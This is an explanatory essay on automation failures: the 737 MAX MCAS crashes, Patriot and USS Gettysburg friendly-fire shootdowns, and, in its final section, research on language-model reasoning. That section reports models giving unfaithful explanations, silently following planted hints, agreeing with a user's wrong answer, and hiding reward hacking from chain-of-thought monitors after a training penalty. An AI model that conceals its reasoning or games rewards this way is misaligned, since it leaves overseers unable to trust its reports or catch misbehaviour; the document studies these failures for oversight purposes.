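The false reading set off several alarms at once. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the left and right displays showed different speeds and altitudes, with a warning message for each mismatch. None of these alarms was about trim. Because a stall warning means that the nose is too high, nose-down trim could even look appropriate.

The Lion Air crew responded to the disagreement about speed. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The first officer took more than a minute to find it and was still working through it almost three minutes later, while answering air traffic control. The crew had earlier unknowingly stopped MCAS by extending the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS started again when they retracted the flaps. Pilots who knew that extending the flaps stops MCAS would have had a reason to try extending them again.

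The pilots' knowledge of the 737 could mislead them. An older system, Speed Trim, also turns the trim wheel during manual flight, and the Indonesian investigators thought a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake one for the other. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS, which Boeing had designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway, but MCAS stopped whenever the captain pressed his trim switch, as a normally working system would.

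Boeing had chosen to leave MCAS out of the manuals. In 2013, its staff planned to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, a few hours after managers had approved a more powerful version of MCAS, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the more powerful version, and the House Committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

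### The crew that recovered

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the Committee that manuals should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, not details of its systems. This view has some merit, because the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser works even if the pilot doesn't know what is driving the electric trim motor. The pilot holds the column firmly, disengages the autopilot and automatic throttle, disconnects the motor with two cutout switches, and trims by hand. Koenig and Krisher, in *Safety board*, report Boeing's view that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow this procedure.

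The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same sensor error, shaking control column and alerts. After the stabilizer had moved automatically several times, the captain set the trim switches to cutout, which disconnected its motor. He then reconnected the motor, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again and left it off. He found the right remedy this way without knowing about MCAS. In Fortune (2018), the retired NTSB investigator Roger Cox asked why one crew had coped and the next had not, and the article noted that the second crew had controlled the aircraft for about ten minutes.

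A third pilot, who was off duty in the cockpit, contributed to the recovery. The House Committee credits him with recognising the problem and telling the other two what to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports only that he helped to disable the system after the captain had asked for assistance. The NTSB writes only that "the crew" noticed the trim moving. If the third pilot spotted the pattern, the recovery is weak evidence about a normal crew of two, because he did not have to fly, read checklists or answer the radio. If the captain spotted it, two pilots might have managed alone. Either way, the crew acted only after several trim movements, so the recovery shows that the procedure could work but does not support the four-second assumption.

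The next crew did not benefit from the discovery. The captain reported the speed and altitude alerts to the engineers, but not the shaking column or his use of the cutout switches.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. One was the crew's weakness in manual flying, checklists and communication, which trainers had seen before (Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). Both pilots had thousands of hours on the 737, so inexperience is not a sufficient explanation.

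The Ethiopian accident is harder to explain by ignorance of MCAS, which was public knowledge after the first crash. In November 2018 the FAA had also ordered an expanded runaway stabilizer procedure that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor. The crew discussed the cutout switches after the second automatic stabilizer movement and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the engines remained at takeoff thrust.

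The cutout switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. To get it back, the crew had to reconnect the motor, which gave MCAS control of it too. Based on the flight recorder data, the crew appears to have done this about half a minute before impact. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew departed from the FAA's procedure, which told pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. But by the time they found the right remedy, they had used up much of their time and were flying an aircraft that was difficult to hold level.

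### What investigators concluded and what changed

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in a statement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not determine whether they were at fault.

The House Committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. Democratic staff wrote its report, which the committee's Republicans called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

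Boeing's own records and staff accounts show that people inside the company also misunderstood MCAS. In 2016, one engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. But the aircraft's electronics checked the sensor's circuits, which can work even when the sensor points the wrong way. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the Committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow response could be catastrophic.

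The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Updates*, it stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, which would have kept it off on all three flights. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Boeing had already used similar limits in the MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker, which takes readings from two sensors, acts once per activation, and lets pilots switch it off by pulling back on the column.

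The FAA's (2020) requirements for the repaired aircraft took effect on 20 November 2020. Besides the control software, the FAA required new display software, rerouted trim wiring, a sensor test and revised crew procedures. Boeing had promised in 2019 to update its manuals and pilot training. Regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London in September 2020 to review the proposed training course.

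For the MAX, the new limit on MCAS made the four-second assumption less important, because a pilot who reacts slowly can still hold the nose up. Other aircraft may rely on the same assumption. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could trigger, to develop tested methods for checking how pilots respond, and to require cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

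## Air-defence crews: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The pilots of the 737 MAX could feel the control column growing heavy, but an air-defence crew usually has only symbols on a screen to work from. It may have less than a minute to decide whether one of them is a missile or a friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier. One missile destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet.

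### From radar echo to symbol

An air-defence computer combines successive radar echoes from the same object into a track, which records the object's position, height, speed and heading. It then compares the track with criteria engineers wrote in advance. For example, an object falling steeply at several times the speed of sound matches the criteria for a ballistic missile. The system also transmits a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. (IFF codes come in numbered types called Mode 1, Mode 4 and so on, which are unrelated to a machine's operating mode.) A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed or its codes may be missing.

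MIT Technology Review explains that the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen at a Patriot control station. An icon shows what the computers concluded, but not how easily the same track could have fitted a different conclusion.

In *Patriot Wars*, the US Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes two Patriot modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

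Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were advised not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an interception. Hawley recounts anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but says the Army came home confident in the automatic mode and kept using it.

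### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003, flying at the published speeds and heights. As it began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

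The British board of inquiry traced the symbol to the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them "very broad". The Cove, an Australian Army publication, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features the system analysed. A Tornado descending towards its base met the criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria can miss an unfamiliar missile, but the planners in this war knew they were facing Iraq's missiles.

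The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted code, would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft also used the simpler Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though if the Tornado's equipment had lost power altogether, it might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

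The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The board put the decision time at about one minute. According to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal, the crew had less than a minute and was monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction. These figures may cover different parts of the event, but the difference matters because the crew could perhaps have called headquarters through the other battery in three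 minutes, but not in ten seconds. The board had statements from both British and American witnesses, so its figure is probably the best guide.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may die. The Army had made this choice for crews in advance by training them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms.

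### Accurate per flight, unreliable per shot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the shootdowns with the scale of the air campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. By Hawley's count, US crews fired on 11 targets in all, so the two mistaken shots at their own side made up 18% of their engagements, even though they amounted to only one for every 20,500 sorties.

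Both figures describe the same performance. The first encourages people to trust a machine, but the second is closer to what a crew needs when a symbol appears, because the crew is no longer deciding about the thousands of aircraft that were correctly ignored. The type of symbol also mattered. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles, and the only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case is too few to calculate an error rate, and the count leaves out any false symbols that crews rejected. Still, the record suggests that experience with one kind of symbol was a poor reason to trust another.

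Before the war, the Army had evidence from operational tests that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, as Hawley found when he reviewed the system's history at the Army's request. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and crew training never included the warnings, so crews could go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

Their ability to notice such a mistake had also declined. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for keeping track of other aircraft "have atrophied". This fits Bainbridge's argument about fading skill, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the Army had stopped teaching those skills.

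### The order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only meant the crews to prepare, but with the batteries still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

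The effect of the order depended on a mode that the tactical director either did not know about or had forgotten:

| Launchers | Batteries in semi-automatic mode | Batteries in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | No missile can leave | No missile can leave |
| Ready | Patriot waits for an operator to authorise a shot | **Patriot fires unless an operator stops it** |

This is the same kind of mode confusion that Palmer's captain experienced. While the launchers were on standby, both modes had the same result, so a wrong belief about the mode had no visible consequence until the order arrived. The commanders had added the standby step to give people more control, but it turned a routine word, "ready", into a command to fire. The rules fit in a table of four cells, and an exhaustive check like Rushby's would have found the conflict at once.

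There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. Patriot's newest missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and this one found an F/A-18 flown by Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). On this account, the computer had reported a missile where there was nothing and had never classified the aircraft itself. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 report describe the event more simply, as a jet misclassified as a ballistic missile. If the computer did report a missile where there was nothing, even a perfect method of telling jets from missiles would not have prevented the launch.

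An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained it to do. Both views can be right, because information that would have saved the pilot may have been available, but a crew that believed it was shooting at a ballistic missile had little reason to look for it.

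### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and similar restrictions still applied in 2017. The remedy worked partly by luck, because no more ballistic missiles came. They often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions. It also wanted the services to repair Mode 4 IFF, which had "performed very poorly" in both exercises and the war, and to improve how systems share tracks. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended having every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after takeoff and modifying the Tornado so that every IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

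The Army revised Patriot's software and tried out a new coordination centre meant to give the people making the decision a wider picture than two operators in a van could have. During the trial, mistaken engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. He also judged the crews' preparation for the trial inadequate, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the new equipment.

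Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It rehearsed incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to query the system about how it had classified a track. But courses were not much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes when a test departed from its script. Hawley came to doubt that training alone could solve the problem. Like Bainbridge, he thought people were poorly suited to monitoring automation, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise such a system reliably. He thinks automatic firing is necessary against a large salvo of missiles, but he objects to using a mode designed for that situation when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

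### USS Gettysburg

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Watchstanders in the ship's combat information centre assemble a picture of the surrounding air and sea for the captain. They use Aegis, which links the ship's radar, computers and weapons; IFF (identification friend or foe); and Link 16, a data network that friendly ships and aircraft use to share their positions.

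Gettysburg's watch team had little practice with the rest of the group. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut an earlier joint exercise from ten days to two. Gettysburg took no part in planning the air strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen on 21 December 2024, and some of the watch team did not know when or how the jets would return.

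The Houthis responded sooner than expected. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the US carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, so the crew's fear of another missile was reasonable. Commanders reassigned strike aircraft to help with the defence. According to Air Force Times' account of the 152-page investigation, the reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

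Several sources of information then failed at about the same time. As the jets returned, a new watch team was taking over, unaware that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on the airborne early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. Link 16 had performed poorly for weeks. It had been down for about three hours that evening and had come back more than two hours before the shots.

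Watchstanders believed all friendly aircraft had landed. When two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Gettysburg fired at both within about a minute. The first crew saw the missile turn towards their jet and ejected. The second crew switched on their afterburners and considered ejecting, but waited, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. A call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio. The officer overseeing the battle for the strike group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

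### How much the equipment contributed

The public accounts disagree about the equipment's role. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and does not mention equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also reported the IFF malfunction.

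Faulty equipment clearly contributed to USS Gettysburg's decision to fire on a Navy F/A-18 in 2024. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, published in The War Zone, quotes passages from the investigation that describe several kinds of intermittent IFF failure and list the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of that decision. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults. But the investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and compensated for the deficiencies in both equipment and training, and that he was wrong to fire given all the information available to him. They found that he had low situation awareness and that his team was unable to help him regain it.

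A contact's failure to reply to an IFF query is weaker evidence that it is a missile when IFF is unreliable, and the operators did not know that it was. Suppose that one in ten unidentified contacts near the carrier is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. Missiles never reply to IFF queries. If the equipment works and only 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a missile is 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft, and the chance that a silent contact is a missile rises from 10% to about 92%. If the equipment is faulty and half of all friendly aircraft appear silent, the chance rises only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one sentence at the change of watch saying that IFF was not working properly could have helped more than an extra minute later.

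The decision also depended on how the crew treated the label "unknown". Patriot's computer had wrongly labelled the Tornado a missile, but Gettysburg's display showed the jets only as unknown, and the crew treated them as hostile. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that "multiple data points" should have indicated friendly aircraft. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offers one reason in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He writes that in the state of alert that night, the defending ships had to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly. Under such a rule, a fault that hides a friendly aircraft's identification reply can be enough to make that aircraft a target.

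Eyer also believes that people aboard Gettysburg already had the information to identify the jet as friendly. In his account, one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the radar's coverage was reduced. Another recognised the jet's radar emissions and pressed a button to report them, but the software delayed the message. Someone on the carrier announced over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through. Eyer wrote before the Navy published its investigation and did not name his sources, so these details are weaker evidence than the investigators' findings, though they fit the finding about a lack of forceful backup.

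### Was opacity to blame?

All these machines were programmed automation, so the questions are what the crews could have found out and what would have stopped them even without more information.

| Target | What the crew could not see | What else might have prevented the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | How broad the missile criteria were, and that the Tornado's IFF had failed | Practice with false alarms, a direct link to headquarters, return routes planned around the batteries |
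| F/A-18, 2003 | That interference had created the track | Knowing that in automatic mode "ready" meant "fire" |
| F/A-18s, 2024 | Software faults affecting IFF | A warning about IFF at the change of watch, familiarity with the return plan, a forceful objection by voice |

The Tornado shootdown is the best case for blaming opacity. The Patriot crew obeyed the rules of engagement and acted as trained, and nothing about the symbol on their screen indicated that a descending jet could produce it. But the Tornado was opaque to its own crew too. The airmen could have followed the coalition's procedures for aircraft with failed IFF, but apparently nothing in the cockpit showed that theirs had failed. A warning light there might have done more to prevent the shootdown than a better explanation on the Patriot screen, which the battery's crew would have had to read, understand and weigh against their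 training within a minute.

The 2003 F/A-18 is a narrower case because the tactical director could have avoided the launch without understanding how the computer had formed the false track. He needed to know one fact about the mode, which could have been taught or displayed beside the launcher status. On Gettysburg, earlier watchstanders knew about the IFF failures, but the new team did not, largely because the information wasn't passed on. Hidden software faults made the ship's picture worse, but the crew did not need to diagnose them to know that a missing IFF reply proved little.

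Lack of time only partly explains these events. The crews had no time to investigate in the decisive minutes, but the Army had had years to pass on its test results, and Gettysburg's crew had seen IFF fail repeatedly before that night. The Army and Gettysburg's crew could have understood much of the problem before the engagements began.

A clearer view of the computer's conclusions would also have done little to help the crew of USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser. On 3 July 1988, Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, and the crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry attributed this largely to stress and to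 operators fitting the data to the attack they expected. The design was also partly at fault, because the display gave the height as a number and operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley noted that human factors specialists had discussed Vincennes widely, but he found no mention of it when he reviewed the Army's human factors assessments of Patriot.

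## How AI models reach answers and how they explain them

The criteria a Patriot computer used to classify a Tornado jet as a missile were too broad, but engineers had written them down, so investigators could examine them afterwards. Nobody writes the rules a language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve, and the methods it learns are spread across those numbers.

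Unlike an autopilot, a language model can give an account of its reasoning. The account is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Even a faithful account is useful to an operator only if reading it leads to better decisions. Researchers have tested both whether these accounts are faithful and whether they improve decisions.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) describes research on how the company's AI model Claude 3.5 Haiku performs simple tasks. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how one feature strengthens or suppresses another. In one task, the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any working.

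The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using in effect a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

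The researchers altered the table to check that it affected the output. They had found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in text that did not look like arithmetic, including a citation of a scientific journal, where the model was predicting the year of publication from the volume number, 36, and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

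The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method, which children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to add "in its head" without any such examples. On this view, the model was not lying when it gave a good description of how a person would do the sum, because its skill at explaining addition has little connection to its skill at adding.

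Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring gives its size, and its position around the spring gives its place in a repeating cycle. They propose that the models add by rotation. On a dial with ten positions, for example, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, and the digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that manipulates circular representations of numbers, for example to work out which month comes six months after August.

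### Where the schoolbook picture fails

An operator who believed the model carries the 1 would be wrong about how it works but would still predict most of its answers. As with autopilots, a simplified picture can be good enough, but this one is less useful for predicting errors. Someone who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85 instead of 95. A model that estimates the sum's size poorly could just as easily produce 105, and the correct last digit might make that answer look carefully worked out.

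The forum post *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59* describes a test in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was asked for the remainder when 1,025 is divided by 57. The correct answer is 56. The model gave a probability of 53% to 59 and 46% to 58. People get remainders wrong too, but few would give one larger than the number they were dividing by, so someone checking for human mistakes would not have known to look for this one. This was one informal test of a model answering without written working, and a commenter argued that the model would have corrected itself almost instantly if it had been allowed to reason first.

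Tracing can reveal such methods, but it takes too long to use in an emergency. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the trace of a prompt only tens of words long, and their tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Rushby's search of the autopilot was much faster because he could give his program a complete list of rules.

### When the written steps do real work

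In the addition study, the model had no chance to show its working. On longer problems, a language model usually writes a chain of thought before it answers, and everything it has written influences what it writes next. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading this text gives people a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. On a hard enough task, the model needs the written steps as a kind of working memory, so at least some of the reasoning that matters has to appear in the text. They also warn that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and could become less effective if developers change how they build models.

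Anthropic's researchers compared a model's written reasoning with the activity inside it. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was working out the root, and features for the square root of 64 were active. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not easily calculate, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

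In the third case, the model had to multiply that cosine by five and round down, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the suggestion. Since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and its remaining steps led to 4. The cosine is actually about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the correct answer is 3. A reader who could not calculate the cosine could not have told from the text that the model had started from the user's answer.

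### Planting a hint

Because tracing is so slow, researchers usually test faithfulness from the outside. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The result is a rate:

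**admission rate = switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ switches caused by the hint**

The second number needs a correction, since models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option 40 times and to one of the two remaining options 4 times. That suggests about 2 switches per option happen by chance, so the hint caused about 38 of the 40. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 cases, the admission rate is 10 out of 38, or about 26%.

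Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out a hint it had used than when they mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not a sign of a more candid one.

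These rates describe models that are now well out of date, and even then they depended heavily on the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 acknowledged being influenced 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length. The test's design also makes omission more likely, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing out any reasoning. When the evaluation group METR repeated the exercise in 2025 with hints too complicated to use without written reasoning, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hint. Together, these studies suggest that a chain of thought is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer than when an influence is simple enough to act without being written down.

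Newer research suggests that models need written reasoning less and less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how far they can control what the chain contains. Better basic training and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and model-generated data could increase models' control over the chain. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, but the researchers conclude that monitoring through written reasoning will become harder as models grow more intelligent. The British government's AI Security Institute tested unreleased models and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are already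 weakening.

### A penalty on the reasoning

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. In October 2026, Google disclosed that in a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. The run was not part of any production model.

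In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

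Suppose that 20 of every 100 solutions contain a hack, and that a reviewer accepts every solution whose reasoning does not mention one. At the start of the run, the reviewer would accept about 82 solutions, including 2 with a hack. By the end, the reviewer would accept about 87, including 7 with a hack. The share of accepted solutions that contain a hack would rise from under 3% to over 8%, while the number of warnings would fall.

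Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, so that the penalty could not act on them directly. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. This is one pair of small runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The mechanism is easy to understand, though, since a model can reduce a penalty on its words by changing them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

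### Guessing what a model can do

Most people form their view of a model from the answers they have seen it give, without ever reading a chain of thought closely, let alone tracing the model's features. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed participants how a person or a model had answered one question, and asked whether the same person or model would answer a different question correctly. They collected almost 19,000 such judgements across 79 subjects and tasks, and compared them with how language models performed.

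People predicted what a model could do from the answers they had seen, much as they would with another person. A student who can solve a university physics problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, so one good answer is a reason to trust the student on many easier questions. A language model may solve the hard problem and still fail at the easier ones. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have chosen to give them. Their success on hard questions had encouraged people to trust them on others where they failed, whereas the smaller models' limits were obvious.

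Models newer than GPT-4 make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to predict, since operators see fewer failures to learn from.

A model's explanations can make people too confident in its answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's accuracy and with the probability the model assigned to each answer. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, although the answers were no more accurate.

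The researchers also found a partial remedy. When they changed the wording to express doubt where the model's internal probability was low, people's estimates came closer to the truth. The model's internal probabilities therefore contained some information about when it was likely to be wrong, which its usual wording left out. The remedy doesn't help when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, because wording that accurately reflects that probability will also sound confident.

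### What explanations do to decisions

A person can feel too sure and still make the right choice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured the choices themselves. They recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 cases. Half the participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the prediction with the facts, while the other three also read an explanation written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

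None of the explanations significantly affected accuracy, but people followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. There was weaker evidence of the same effect for mild persuasion. The effect tapered off with extreme persuasion, perhaps because participants found those explanations unconvincing.

People can follow a mostly correct model more often without becoming more accurate, because they may also follow its wrong advice more often. Suppose the model is right in 70 cases out of 100. If people follow its correct advice 5 percentage points more often, they gain 3.5 correct decisions per 100 cases. If they also follow its wrong advice 5 points more often, they lose 1.5. The net gain of 2 is small enough to be hard to distinguish from random variation, and it vanishes if reliance on wrong advice rises by about 12 points. In the experiment, reliance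 on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some cases more.

The explanations made people more willing to accept the model's advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Consistent with this, 23% of people did better than the model with mild persuasion and 24% with extreme persuasion, compared with 30% with the prediction alone and 31% with a neutral explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, and the analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so both are weaker evidence than the main finding on accuracy.

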